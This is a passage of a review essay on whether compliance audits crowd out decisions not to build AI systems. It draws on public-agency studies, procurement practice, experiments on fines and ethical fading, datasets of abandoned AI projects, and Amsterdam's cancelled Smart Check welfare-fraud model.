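Kawakami, Coston and colleagues (2024) came closer to the threshold question in *Studying Up Public Sector AI*, which examined how US public agencies decide whether to go ahead with a proposed AI tool. They interviewed 16 people at three agencies, from leaders to frontline workers. One agency had developed a tool to score reports of possible child maltreatment but never used it, because a director opposed it. The director, a member of a minority who had been a teenage parent and had once been the subject of a call to child services, doubted that the tool would have helped. The manager of the development team thought this was a mistake, because the tool would probably have rated the director's family as very low risk.

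Somebody in that agency did ask whether to use the system, and the agency decided not to. The decision required only one person with enough power, not a formal procedure. It also depended on who held the post, and participants said that successive leaders had taken quite different views of AI. If the manager was right, families lost a tool that would have cleared some of them of suspicion.

People with less power had less influence. Leaders and developers tended to attribute frontline workers' doubts to a misunderstanding of the technology, which they tried to correct by describing its benefits. The workers had practical objections, including the labour of entering data consistently and the chance that a lawyer would use a wrong score in court. They usually first saw a tool when the agency piloted it, and one said that colleagues ran it without really evaluating it. An analyst who kept asking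 whom the tools were meant to benefit said that people were tired of hearing the question.

Lawyers had advised some agencies not to build a new tool because its scores could become evidence against the agency in a lawsuit. They were rejecting the tool before it was developed, but to protect the agency rather than the public. One leader avoided lawyers for this reason, complaining that they thought only about risks and never about the benefit to families.

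In these accounts, enthusiasm for AI did more than paperwork to weaken dissent. The account closest to Power's theory is that of a developer who hoped to win over sceptical staff by applying accuracy and fairness measures to human decisions, which would turn a dispute about using algorithms into a comparison of scores. But the sample is small, and the agencies largely selected it. Only three of the 19 suitable agencies the researchers had identified took part, and the researchers' contacts there chose who would speak.

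In *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, Pandey and Saxena (2026) analysed 22 documents about the scoring of calls to a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, and about police surveillance technology in Detroit and Oakland. They argue that agencies record public participation in forms that administrators can count and verify, and that demands not to deploy a system are lost in the process. They call this the legibility trap. For instance, an Allegheny County leaflet mentions six meetings on the project as a sign of the county's commitment to public engagement, but doesn't record what residents said at them.

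The county also commissioned an ethics review, and the reviewers found it hard to imagine an ethical argument against using the most accurate tool available. Pandey and Saxena object that the reviewers never asked whether it was right to treat signs of poverty as signs of danger to a child. This is close to what Power meant by colonisation, since the reviewers had made accuracy their test of what was ethical. Better accuracy matters ethically when errors leave children in danger, but it can't settle which facts about a family the state may use.

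The Detroit case is less convincing. In September 2020 residents asked the city council to end a facial recognition contract, and the council voted to renew it. Pandey and Saxena say the council treated testimony about racist surveillance as one more preference to weigh against public safety. Their source for that meeting is a local radio station's report, which may have left out much of the debate. The council also heard demands to end the contract before it voted, so it did decide whether to use the technology at all, even if it decided badly. Pandey and Saxena treat Oakland as a partial exception, because its council must find that the benefits of a surveillance technology outweigh the costs before approving it.

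### Tools that arrive without a review

Cities buy most of their AI from vendors, so whether to have a system is often a purchasing decision. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 19 employees of seven US cities, held between December 2023 and June 2024. Five of the seven cities had no capacity to develop their own AI. The researchers found the cities through professional contacts, and large cities were overrepresented, so a typical small town may well have less oversight than these cities did.

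A large purchase starts with a public request for proposals. In one city, ten employees scored each vendor from 1 to 15 on criteria such as the project plan and the team's qualifications. This procedure works well for choosing between vendors, but it begins after somebody has decided to buy. The IT department's reviewers typically checked security, ease of use and compatibility with the city's other software. They usually assumed that software did what its seller said, which is reasonable for a payroll program but not for a fraud model.

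Governments acquire many AI tools without even these steps. Employees can make purchases below a certain price on a government card, and in some cities they can adopt a free or cheap tool without telling anyone. Some governments join a contract that another government has negotiated, or accept a donation. The software company Palantir, for example, donated its predictive policing system to New Orleans. The purchasing rules date from a time when price was a fair guide to risk, so a free tool that records residents' conversations gets less scrutiny than an expensive fleet of buses. These systems escape the threshold question because nobody checks them at all, rather than because checks crowd it out.

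Some cities have since added questions about AI to their standard forms, and Power's theory fits these cases better. A privacy specialist called Jennifer (a pseudonym, like all the names in the study) said that her city asked vendors for performance figures and then had no idea whether the answers were good. The city had a record of its request and the figures it received, but nobody on the staff could use them to reject anything.

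Tight budgets also push organisations from judging towards checking. The Roosevelt Institute's *AI and Government Workers* notes that people have promoted AI to state and local governments as a way to raise productivity when funding is short. An office that can't afford more caseworkers will find it harder to turn down software sold as a way to manage without them.

### Explanations that don't involve displacement

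Despite all these pressures, audits may not have displaced anything, because organisations may hardly ever have asked whether to build. *Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support* (2018) reports interviews with 27 people, mostly public servants and contractors, in late 2016, before there were audit rules for AI. Projects were starting without a central mandate, and the researchers found no coordinating body with a reliable list of them. Officials may still have discussed whether each project was needed, but nothing obliged them to.

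The record for companies is similar. Deng and colleagues reviewed studies from before about 2022 in which individual volunteers did much of the fairness testing, often after a public scandal, and documentation was frequently missing. More recent studies describe teams that look for possible bias while still defining the problem. One researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they thought people had come to take AI ethics more seriously. One would expect the opposite if the new procedures had displaced ethical discussion. However, a team can take ethics more seriously and still spend all of the extra attention on bias.

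Another possibility is that organisations decide outside the audit whether to have a system. Legislators ban some uses, councils vote on contracts, and directors block tools they dislike. Budgets may stop more systems than any of these, since several of the city employees Johnson and colleagues interviewed recalled turning down AI because it cost too much. (How often organisations drop projects for such reasons is a matter for the survey of abandoned systems.) But a refusal based on price may not hold once the price falls. Prices have fallen a long way, and one city in the study ran a generative AI pilot for five dollars.

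Formal procedure can also help people who want to say no. Deng and colleagues found that practitioners often invoke regulations, including ones not yet in force, to persuade managers to pay for work the managers would otherwise treat as optional. In Johnson and colleagues' study, an IT director called Rebecca worked for a city that required an approved review for every AI purchase. A vendor told her that basic information about its model's performance was proprietary. That answer was unacceptable under city policy, so she refused the purchase. Reviewers in other cities met the same kind of vendor but had no power over the final decision, and many of those purchases went ahead.

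The comparison is informal, because the cities differed in other ways too, but it suggests that a compulsory review does the most good when the reviewer can refuse. It also counts against displacement, since without the review Rebecca would have had no recognised reason to object and might not have known about the purchase. However, her ground for refusing was that the vendor had withheld information her city's policy required. If the vendor had supplied good performance figures, she would have needed another ground, and the policy might not have allowed her to object to the system's purpose.

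## Experiments on whether formal rules displace moral judgement

If compliance rules displace the question of whether to build a system, people who work under them should raise it less often than they otherwise would. Interviews can't settle this, because companies with many compliance forms also differ in other ways from companies with few. An experimenter can instead impose a rule on some people at random and compare them with the rest. Psychologists and economists have done this mostly with fines, and two of their results from around 2000 are the classic evidence that formal rules can crowd out moral judgement.

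### A small fine for pollution

Tenbrunsel and Messick (1999), in *Sanctioning Systems, Decision Frames, and Cooperation*, asked participants to imagine running a factory that emits toxic gas. The industry had agreed to run its scrubbers, which clean the gas, 80% of the time, partly to prevent legislation. Scrubbers are expensive to run, so each factory gains by cheating as long as most of the others comply. Some participants learned that there would be no inspections. Others faced either a 5% chance of being caught and fined $50,000 or a more than 50% chance of being caught and fined $2 million. The expected fine for cheating was therefore $2,500 under the weak system and more than $1 million under the strong one.

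Participants under the weak system cooperated less than those who faced no inspections. The second of the three studies suggested that this was because sanctions led people to see the choice as a business decision instead of an ethical one. On this account, only people who see a business decision compare the fine with the cost of the scrubbers, and a small fine isn't enough to make them cooperate.

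This is good evidence that a formal rule can change which question people think they are answering. New York's law on hiring software resembles the weak system, since employers have had little reason to expect an inspection. But even the participants who saw the decision as ethical were deciding how much to run the scrubbers, not whether the factory should exist. The rule also came with a fine, whereas many AI checklists carry no penalty, so applying the result to them is a guess.

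Tenbrunsel and Messick later used the term "ethical fading" for the way ethics can drop out of a decision. Bazerman and Tenbrunsel (2011), in *Ethical Breakdowns*, give the example of the Ford Pinto, a 1970s car whose fuel tank tended to leak and catch fire in rear-end collisions. Ford's managers compared the cost of a redesign with the cost of lawsuits and deaths, and decided that paying off the lawsuits was cheaper. Bazerman and Tenbrunsel suspect that few of them thought they were making an unethical choice. Here a cost-benefit analysis, not a compliance rule, displaced moral judgement. Bazerman and Tenbrunsel advise companies to avoid "forcing" ethics through surveillance and sanctions, and to have staff ask what ethical implications a decision might have. Their advice doesn't rule out checklists, since a company could include that question on one.

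They also describe an experiment in which participants acted as auditors, approving or rejecting estimates of the money in a jar. The auditors earned a share of the jar for each approval but risked a $5 fine for approving an exaggerated estimate. Over 16 rounds the estimates rose to the same suspicious level, gradually for some auditors and abruptly for others. Auditors were twice as likely to approve the final estimates after a gradual rise. Something similar could happen to a software project that passes a review at every stage, if each reviewer considers only what has changed since the last review.

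### Late parents in Haifa

In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, over 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and when parents came late, a teacher had to wait with the children. After four weeks of counting late arrivals, the researchers had six randomly chosen centres announce a fine of 10 shekels, then about $2.70, for parents who were ten or more minutes late. The other four centres changed nothing. At the start of week 17, the six centres dropped the fine without explanation.

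| Late arrivals per centre per week | Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | During the fine (weeks 5–16) | After the fine (weeks 17–20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness roughly doubled at the centres with the fine and stayed high after the fine ended. People often cite this as proof that a price drives out a moral obligation, and Gneezy and Rustichini offer that as an explanation. Parents may have thought of the waiting teacher as generous and been careful not to take advantage of her. On this account, the fine led them to see her time as a service they could buy, and they still saw it that way after the fine ended.

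Their other main explanation is that the fine showed parents how lenient the owner was, which doesn't involve morality. The parents' contract didn't say what would happen if they came late, so they may have worried that the centre would eventually impose a drastic penalty, such as expelling the child. They inferred from the small fine that the owner was mild and that this was probably the worst she would do. They tested her over the next few weeks, found that nothing else happened, and came late more often. Removing the fine didn't make her seem any stricter. Gneezy and Rustichini say their data can't refute either explanation.

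If the moral explanation is right, a weak audit law may stop an employer from asking whether its hiring software is fair to applicants. If the other explanation is right, the employer has only learned how little the city will do to enforce the law, and stricter enforcement should fix the problem.

### Evidence that rules can strengthen norms

In 2020, another group of researchers described the day-care situation to online survey respondents, and ran a similar survey about reporting income for tax. Respondents said they would be late less and under-report less if they faced a fine, and went back to their earlier answers once the fine was gone. The researchers found very little sign that fines crowded out social motives. Survey answers are weaker evidence than what parents did, but the researchers could measure motives, which the original study could only infer.

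Bar-Ilan and Sacerdote (2001), in *The Response to Fines and Probability of Detection*, found in the field that drivers ran far fewer red lights when the fine or the chance of getting caught rose, which also fits ordinary deterrence theory. This doesn't contradict the day-care result, because the Haifa parents went from no fine to a small one, whereas a higher fine for an act that everyone already knows is illegal need not change how people see it.

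Balliet, Mulder and Van Lange (2011), in *Reward, Punishment, and Cooperation*, combined 187 results from experiments in which self-interest conflicted with a group's interest. Punishment raised cooperation by 0.70 standard deviations on average. If cooperation followed a bell curve, the average person facing punishment would cooperate more than about three-quarters of the people not facing it. Rewards raised cooperation by 0.51 standard deviations, which was not statistically distinguishable from the effect of punishment. So weak fines that backfire are an exception. But these experiments measured how much people cooperated, and someone can cooperate purely to avoid a fine.

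Chui and Grieder (2019) also measured moral judgement in *The Effects of Investigative Sanctioning Systems on Wrongdoing, Reporting, and Helping*. In their game, one player could harm another while a third looked on, and the researchers varied the chance that an investigation would detect the harm. When detection was more likely, players judged the harmful act to be more unethical and less typical, and these judgements explained part of the fall in wrongdoing. Chui and Grieder conclude that sanctions don't have to crowd out ethics. However, they mainly compared stronger systems with weaker ones, so a weak system could still be worse than none, as Tenbrunsel and Messick found.

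Who takes the blame also matters. In *How The Prospect of Fault Influences Managers' Compliance*, Sooy (2016) gave 480 people with work experience either the scrubber scenario or one about disclosing bad news before a share sale. Participants could break the rule, do the minimum it required, or go further at their own expense to prevent all the harm. Sooy varied the size of the fine, whether the manager or the firm paid it, and whether the settlement included an admission of fault.

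Managers who would have to admit fault personally were more likely to see the decision as an ethical one than managers who would only have to pay. They also complied more often and more fully. Worry about money made people more likely to comply but less likely to do more than the minimum, while worry about reputation and relationships made both more likely. In another test, where managers would admit fault only in private, more of them saw the decision as an ethical one, but they didn't comply more.

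These results suggest that a rule is less likely to push out ethical thinking if a named person has to answer publicly for the decision. The US government's 2025 memorandum takes a step in that direction by requiring an official to accept the risk of each high-impact system. By contrast, a conformity assessment that a vendor files under the company's name resembles a settlement without any admission of fault.

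Rules can also change what people think of their colleagues. *Fighting Noncooperative Behavior in Organizations* reports studies in which sanctions undermined people's trust that others wanted to cooperate, which could then reduce overall cooperation. An engineer who sees colleagues raise ethical problems only when a form requires it might conclude that they don't otherwise care. Sanctions that come from the group itself seem to do better. *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* repeated a 2006 experiment in seven laboratories with 1,008 participants, who could choose between groups that let members reward and punish one another and groups that didn't. In five of the laboratories, as in the original, most people joined the groups that allowed rewards and punishments.

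### Experiments with software developers

Most of what AI developers encounter is paperwork, for which fines are a poor stand-in. In *Datasheets for Datasets Help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data*, Boyd (2021) tested one kind of paperwork, the datasheet, which describes how a dataset was collected, what it contains and what it is suitable for. Boyd gave 23 engineers a deliberately problematic dataset and had them think aloud as they used it to solve a problem. Eleven of them also got a datasheet, and they mentioned ethical issues earlier and more often than the others.

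In Boyd's experiment, documentation prompted moral attention rather than displacing it. The sample was small, however, and the experiment had no equivalent of a compliance checklist, which an engineer can finish and feel that the ethical work is done. A datasheet gives an engineer information without setting a test to pass.

A code of ethics is closer to a formal rule. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, gave 63 students and 105 professional developers short ethical dilemmas from software work. They told some participants to consider the code of the ACM, a professional society for computing, and found no difference between their decisions and those of the other participants. The study therefore gave no evidence that the code improved or replaced participants' judgement.

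More recent experiments have tested tools that suggest possible harms. *Farsight* (2024) describes a tool that people use while writing prompts for a new AI application. It shows them news reports of related incidents and possible harms suggested by a language model. In a study of 42 people building prototypes, participants were better at identifying harms on their own after using it. *RiskRAG* (2025) tested automatically drafted risk reports with developers, designers and media professionals, and found that the reports made them more careful when choosing an AI model for a particular application.

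Boyd and *Farsight* mainly measured whether people noticed problems. *RiskRAG* came closer to measuring a design decision, but its participants were choosing a model for an application that somebody had already decided on. None of these experiments used the share of people who recommended dropping a project as its main result. This gap matters because a team that notices more problems might either abandon the system or repair it.

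### What a label does to the public

*Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski et al., 2023) is also relevant to the legitimation claim. The researchers interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 about a label showing that an AI system had passed an audit. The label increased people's trust in the system and their willingness to use it, especially when the stakes were high. An undeserved label would do the most damage on high-stakes systems, but people also have the most reason to want a real check on them.

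*In Seal We Trust?* (Wischnewski et al., 2024) reported a weaker result. Seals generally had no effect on participants' trust in an AI system, although trust rose among people who trusted the issuer. A city that wanted to reassure its residents would therefore need a certificate from an issuer they already trusted.

Both studies measured trust in a system, and the 2023 one also measured willingness to use it. Neither tested whether a label changes what people think of a system's purpose. Someone might trust an audited fraud model to be accurate and still think the city shouldn't score welfare applicants.

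### How to test displacement directly

A direct test would give many teams the same doubtful proposal and see how many reject it. The proposal could be for software that scores every welfare applicant for fraud, with a plausible budget, a vendor's accuracy figures, and a short account of how the office works now. Each team would include an engineer, a manager and a caseworker. The researchers would randomly assign each team to one of three conditions:

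- **Compliance checklist:** the team completes a form on data quality, bias, security, logging and human oversight.
- **Threshold review:** the team discusses whether the office needs the system, what else it could do, and whether the purpose is acceptable.
- **Neither:** the team spends the same amount of time writing a neutral summary of the proposal.

The summary controls for the time that any form takes up. Without it, a checklist might seem to displace discussion when the team had only run out of time. At the end, every team would write a recommendation in its own words, and the main outcome would be the share of teams recommending "do not build". The researchers should offer a list of options only afterwards, because listing "do not build" from the start would remind the checklist teams of an option the checklist may have led them to forget.

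If teams rejected a doubtful proposal less often with the checklist than with the neutral summary, that would support displacement. If they rejected it about equally often, the checklist would only have left the question out. If they rejected it more often after a threshold review, that would show that asking the question changes decisions. It would not show that the decisions are better, because the review might just make people negative. Some teams should therefore get a sound proposal instead, such as software that finds families who are owed money. A good procedure would make teams reject more of the doubtful proposals without rejecting more of the sound ones.

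The experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose that 30% of teams refuse the doubtful proposal after writing the summary and 15% refuse it after completing the checklist. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need about 120 teams in each condition. The three conditions would require 360 teams, or 1,080 people, not counting those who assess the sound proposal. Starting with individuals would cost less, but the researchers would miss the arguments within a team, where a manager may talk a caseworker out of an objection.

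Even a large experiment would last only an afternoon, and the result wouldn't affect participants' chances of promotion. If checking replaces judgement gradually, as staff adopt the auditors' idea of good work, a short experiment could miss the change. A government could instead randomly assign real proposals to different procedures, but one that considered 40 a year would need nine years to reach 360 proposals.

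## Counts of AI systems that were refused or dropped

Three research teams have collected real cases of organisations turning down AI systems. Their results differ on when and why this happens, largely because each team looked for cases in a different place.

### Reported incidents and practitioners' own projects

One of Chappidi and Singh's two sources was the AIAAIC repository, a crowdsourced list of incidents and controversies involving AI and algorithms, which had 2,109 entries in October 2025. They searched its descriptions of organisations' responses for words such as "scrapped", "suspension" and "withdrawal", and found 143 matches. They removed 52, mostly because the case didn't involve an AI system or the organisation had only changed its system or had later brought it back. That left 91 abandoned systems, about 4% of the repository. Organisations had dropped 77 of the 91 (about 85%)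 after deployment, about 5% at the proposal stage and about 5% during a pilot.

For their other source, Chappidi and Singh surveyed people who build, commission or oversee AI, recruiting them through professional networks. The 28 usable responses described 12 projects that organisations had abandoned and 5 that organisations had continued although the respondent thought they should have stopped. The table compares the reasons in the two sources. A case can have several reasons, and a range means that Chappidi and Singh's text and their summary table give different figures.

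| Reason | Repository (91 cases) | Survey (17 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 | 3 |
| Feedback or resistance from the people involved | 45–48 | 8 |
| Legal concerns | 37–38 | 1 |
| Problems in development, such as poor performance | 23–26 | 14 |
| Organisational dynamics, such as changed priorities | 3–10 | 9 |
| Lack of money, time or expertise | 4 | 9 |

(An appendix lists a second survey project with legal concerns, over data protection.)

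No team in the survey dropped a project over ethical concerns alone. One team worried that its chatbot for applicants to public assistance programmes would misinform people, but the work was also taking too long and few people had used the pilot version. Another team, which wanted to identify high-risk labour operations, was concerned about discrimination and privacy but also couldn't measure what it was trying to predict. The third project had problems in all six categories.

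These projects also ended much earlier than the ones in the repository. Six of the 12 stopped while the team was still defining the problem or collecting data, and only one had reached deployment. Most respondents reported no particular process for deciding whether to build. One project ended when the team realised that a colleague's favoured method "was not scientifically rigorous". In one of the five projects that continued, a respondent warned a client that software for reading leases might produce made-up information, but the client wanted to try AI first.

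The survey has only 17 cases, so even if they were a random sample, the true share involving ethical concerns could be anywhere from about 4% to 43%. The survey is still useful evidence that teams stop projects for ordinary reasons that never reach the news. Some of these reasons amount to a judgement that the system shouldn't exist, as when customers don't want it. Others, such as a shortage of data, leave open whether the system would be acceptable if the team could build it.

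### Cancelled public systems

For *Automating Public Services* (2022), Redden, Brand and colleagues looked for automated systems that governments had paused or cancelled. In 2020 they asked experts for examples and searched news reports and official documents from Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand. Of the 61 cases they found, 31 ended after the system was in use, 9 after a pilot and 3 during development or investigation. The other 18 were bans or moratoria that the researchers classed as pre-emptive.

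On these figures, governments stopped nearly half of the systems before use, compared with 15% in the incident repository. But many of the pre-emptive bans were on facial recognition, which some of the affected police forces may already have tried. Without the bans, the share stopped before use falls to 12 of 43, or 28%.

The most common reason, in 31 of the 61 cases, was an agency's own doubt that the system worked. Criticism or protest from civil society contributed to 26 decisions, critical media coverage to 24 and legal action to 19. Officials' concerns about privacy, fairness or discrimination contributed to only 13. Most officials who rejected a system therefore seem to have objected to its quality, not necessarily to its purpose.

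Doubts about quality didn't always lead to a quick decision. Australia's "robodebt" system sent thousands of people false notices that they owed the government money, and it ran for nearly four years despite reviews, press coverage and legal challenges. The German state of Baden-Württemberg tried out predictive policing software, commissioned an independent evaluation and decided not to continue. The evaluation contributed to that decision, which is evidence against the displacement claim.

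### Campaigns against harmful algorithms

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) covers 40 campaigns to get rid of algorithms that critics considered harmful. In 24 cases, the owners had abandoned the algorithm by the time of the study. The researchers chose well-documented cases from a range of fields, so this 60% share is not a success rate for such campaigns in general. They also counted a product as abandoned even if it had been dropped in only one place.

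They describe six phases, which can overlap or repeat: discovery, diagnosis, dissemination, dialogue, decision and death. In Pittsburgh, the city began a predictive policing pilot with university researchers in February 2017. Residents discovered it in October 2018, when the researchers published an evaluation. Students then requested official records to diagnose what the system did, and in June 2020 they spread their criticism through a petition and public teach-ins. The city replied that the pilot had ended. In September 2020, the council decided to ban predictive policing.

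A chatbot called Tessa, run by the US National Eating Disorders Association, went through the later phases within days. In May 2023 an activist posted screenshots of Tessa giving advice that could trigger an eating disorder, and two days later the association announced it would shut the chatbot down. Johnson and colleagues found that consumer products were generally dropped faster than systems that organisations use to make decisions about other people. Tessa's users could see what it did and complain, whereas people an agency scores may not know the algorithm exists.

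Most owners who abandoned an algorithm did so by choice, and few publicly explained why. Using existing law to force an unwilling owner to stop took years. Lawyers for people in Idaho whose home care budgets an algorithm had cut spent 2,000 hours, and more than $40,000 on experts, before they got a settlement.

Johnson and colleagues also found that large outside audits were highly effective at getting systems abandoned. Many organisations cited *Gender Shades*, an audit of how commercial facial recognition performed by race and gender, when they later suspended the technology's sale or use. The audit measured only how well the technology worked, but it gave people a reason to question whether anyone should have it.

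### Refusals that leave no record

None of these collections is a representative sample of the systems that organisations have considered. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that organisations considered 100 systems, dropped 60 before launch, launched the other 40 and later withdrew 8. Of the 68 decisions to stop, 60, or 88%, came before launch. If an incident repository recorded 6 of the withdrawals, because they followed scandals, but only 1 of the early refusals, 86% of the decisions in it would have come after launch. Chappidi and Singh's figure of 85% is therefore compatible with organisations dropping most bad ideas early.

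Surveys can reach projects that the public never heard of, but only through volunteers who remember them and are willing to talk. Chappidi and Singh's respondents described 23 projects that they thought were right to continue and only 12 that had stopped. That may reflect how often organisations stop projects, or only which projects people remember. The three studies' counts can't be added together, because Johnson and colleagues also drew on the AIAAIC repository, and both they and Redden and colleagues included the PredPol policing software.

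The recorded reasons can be misleading too. Critics of Alpaca, a language model from Stanford University, had complained about misinformation, but when Stanford took it offline, a spokesperson publicly cited only the cost of keeping it running. An organisation may give a dull reason for an embarrassing decision, and a journalist may attribute a budget cut to ethical concerns.

Official inventories cover more systems but give less information about decisions. For *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024), the Dutch national auditor, the Algemene Rekenkamer, asked 70 government organisations to list the AI systems they were using or had tried in the past five years. They reported 433, of which 120 were in use, 167 were continuing experiments, 141 had ended and 5 were of unknown status. The count of ended systems doesn't separate experiments that officials rejected from those that simply finished.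 Only 22 of the 433 systems were in the government's public algorithm register, and 54% of the 433 had no demonstrable risk assessment.

In the US federal inventory for 2025, agencies had retired about 9% of some 3,600 AI uses, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026), from the White House budget office (OMB), defines a retired use as one that was in the previous year's inventory and has since stopped. Agencies have to list it as retired only once. The American figure therefore covers roughly a year, while the Dutch one covers several, so the two don't show that American officials are more reluctant than Dutch ones to drop a system. The American count also leaves out proposals that agencies rejected before they entered the inventory.

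Agencies can also avoid the choice between complying and stopping by relabeling a use. In April 2026, they had to bring "high-impact" uses into line with minimum risk practices or end them. FedScoop reports that around that time several agencies changed their inventories, and some removed the high-impact label from certain uses. Some of the labels may have been wrong, but a use that loses the label no longer has to meet the requirements and never appears as a refusal or a waiver.

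Refusals made in conversation are the hardest to find, as when a manager tells a vendor that the office doesn't need a fraud model. A review board's formal refusals can be counted, and outsiders can follow Amsterdam's welfare model from its first plan to its cancellation. However, these documented cases don't show how many systems managers turned down informally.

### Systems that come back

Many of the entries Chappidi and Singh excluded were systems that had stopped only in one place or for a while. Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but kept running them in Pittsburgh. Malta ended a video surveillance programme and years later appointed a new board to oversee it. HireVue, a hiring software company, removed facial analysis from its screening product and kept the rest.

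A product can also survive after a customer drops it. When the Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, its vendor could still sell to other cities. A month later the vendor changed its name to Geolitica, as Johnson and colleagues recount. In 2023 another police technology company, SoundThinking, bought some of Geolitica's intellectual property, and it still maintains versions of the algorithms.

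Several of the abandoned projects in Chappidi and Singh's survey could also return, since respondents said their organisations might try again with more time, more staff or better partners. In three of the 12 projects, the organisation realised that buying a tool or outsourcing the work would be cheaper or easier. These projects count as abandoned because the organisation stopped building, but it may have ended up with much the same system. Chappidi and Singh recommend that organisations write down the conditions under which they would reconsider a dropped project. That record would also show whether they had objected to the system or only to its cost.

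### What withdrawal leaves behind

Johnson and colleagues found that most owners who abandoned an algorithm after deployment never reconsidered its past decisions. They found no sign, for instance, that employers had gone back to CVs that an abandoned tool had rejected. British exam boards were an exception, and replaced an algorithm's grades with teachers' assessments. In another exception, Arkansas had to pay $460,000 to three people whose home care it had cut, but hundreds of others in the same position got nothing.

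In *AI Debris*, Frimpong (2026) describes six kinds of residue, including false risk scores that stay in people's files, staff who no longer know how to make decisions without the software, and damaged public trust. The best-documented example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Between 2013 and 2019, the tax authority used an algorithm that treated dual nationality as a sign of possible fraud, and wrongly accused about 26,000 families. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Johnson and colleagues write that the government paid every falsely accused family €30,000, but Frimpong cites official reports from 2021 that fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation.

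Little is usually known about the lasting effects of dropped systems. In Frimpong's other example, Amazon gave up an experimental recruiting tool after finding that it marked down CVs containing the word "women's". Nobody has published an account of whether the tool's scores changed how Amazon's recruiters judged applicants afterwards, and Frimpong accepts that any lasting effect is an inference.

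### When organisations decide and what makes them stop

These counts don't show what share of AI systems organisations refuse, or whether most refusals come before or after launch. They are better evidence of why organisations stop. Stopping a system already in use often takes outside pressure. Of the 31 public systems that Redden and colleagues found cancelled after use, 18 ended because of a government review or a legal challenge, and 17 had attracted investigative or critical media coverage. Projects still in development more often end because the team can't make them work, the money runs out or managers lose interest.

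Formal decisions about whether to have a system at all are rare in this record, apart from bans on whole categories such as facial recognition. This gives the absence claim some support in practice, because people do decide whether to go ahead, but often without a procedure that makes anyone responsible. It doesn't support displacement, because late decisions were common before New York's audit law or the EU AI Act. Half of the systems that Redden and colleagues found in 2020 were already in use when governments stopped them.

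Chappidi and Singh suggest using cost to influence decisions, for example by making managers estimate in advance what a lawsuit or a failed launch would cost them. That could stop some harmful projects early, but it would do little against a system that is cheap and accurate but has the wrong purpose. Such a system may also be hard to remove. Johnson and colleagues found that algorithms lasted longer when the people they affected didn't know about them and when other work depended on them. A city's fraud model could easily meet both conditions. Applicants may never learn that it scores them, and after a few years investigators may have no other way of choosing whom to visit.

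## Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model, from first plan to cancellation

Amsterdam began designing a welfare-fraud model called Smart Check in 2019, tried it on real applications in 2023 and cancelled it that November, before investigators came to depend on it. The team followed nearly all the usual advice on responsible AI. More than a year before the trial, a committee that included welfare recipients told the city in writing to stop. The fullest account is Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The city gave the journalists several versions of the model and ran their tests on its own data.

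### How Smart Check worked

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reads the application and can send it to the investigations department. Investigators may ask for bank records, summon the applicant to city hall or visit their home unannounced, and the applicant may wait longer for the money. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a city policy adviser and former fraud investigator. Amsterdam once used a "Fraud Scorecard", which treated education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors.

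Officials wanted Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first selection of cases to investigate. They hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of those cases. They projected savings of €2.4 million a year and expected to spare up to 125 people from debt collection, since anyone who receives too much welfare has to repay the excess. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the aim as preventing such debts rather than catching as many fraudsters as possible.

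The team chose an "explainable boosting machine", which scores each input separately and adds up the results. A caseworker can therefore see how much an applicant's assets, for example, raised the total score. Smart Check used 15 features, including earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The final version left out gender, nationality and age, and the team tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. An application that scored above 0.56 went forward for investigation.

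The team trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. If caseworkers had misjudged one ethnic group more often than others, the model could learn to do the same. The training cases were also very unrepresentative of ordinary applications. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, more than half were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. The city admitted that the label was open to interpretation.

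### Three approvals and one refusal

The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. *Researchworthiness*, the model's official entry in the Algorithm Register, states that the team also completed a data protection impact assessment and the Dutch assessment of fundamental rights and algorithms. The rights assessment begins with the question of why an agency wants an algorithm, so the team had to consider, at least on paper, whether it needed one.

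The Participation Council advised the city on welfare and had up to 15 members, including benefit recipients and advocates. City staff first presented Smart Check to the council in the autumn of 2021, and two more meetings followed. In March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". It called the algorithm disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

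*Slimme Check* (Goelzer, 2024), an account written for the city's research platform Openresearch.amsterdam, lists three objections from the council. The council considered it discriminatory to treat characteristics such as year of birth as signs of fraud. It thought the city was using too much personal data to find a small number of irregularities. It also worried that the city was using algorithms on its residents without transparency or democratic control.

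The city responded to the first objection by removing year of birth and other variables that might discriminate. It also took more care to show that it was using personal data responsibly, and it continued the project. The Participation Council stopped taking part. Paul de Koning, a consultant who managed the pilot, doubted that the members would ever have supported the project, because there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefits system. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, agreed that they had distrusted the project from the start.

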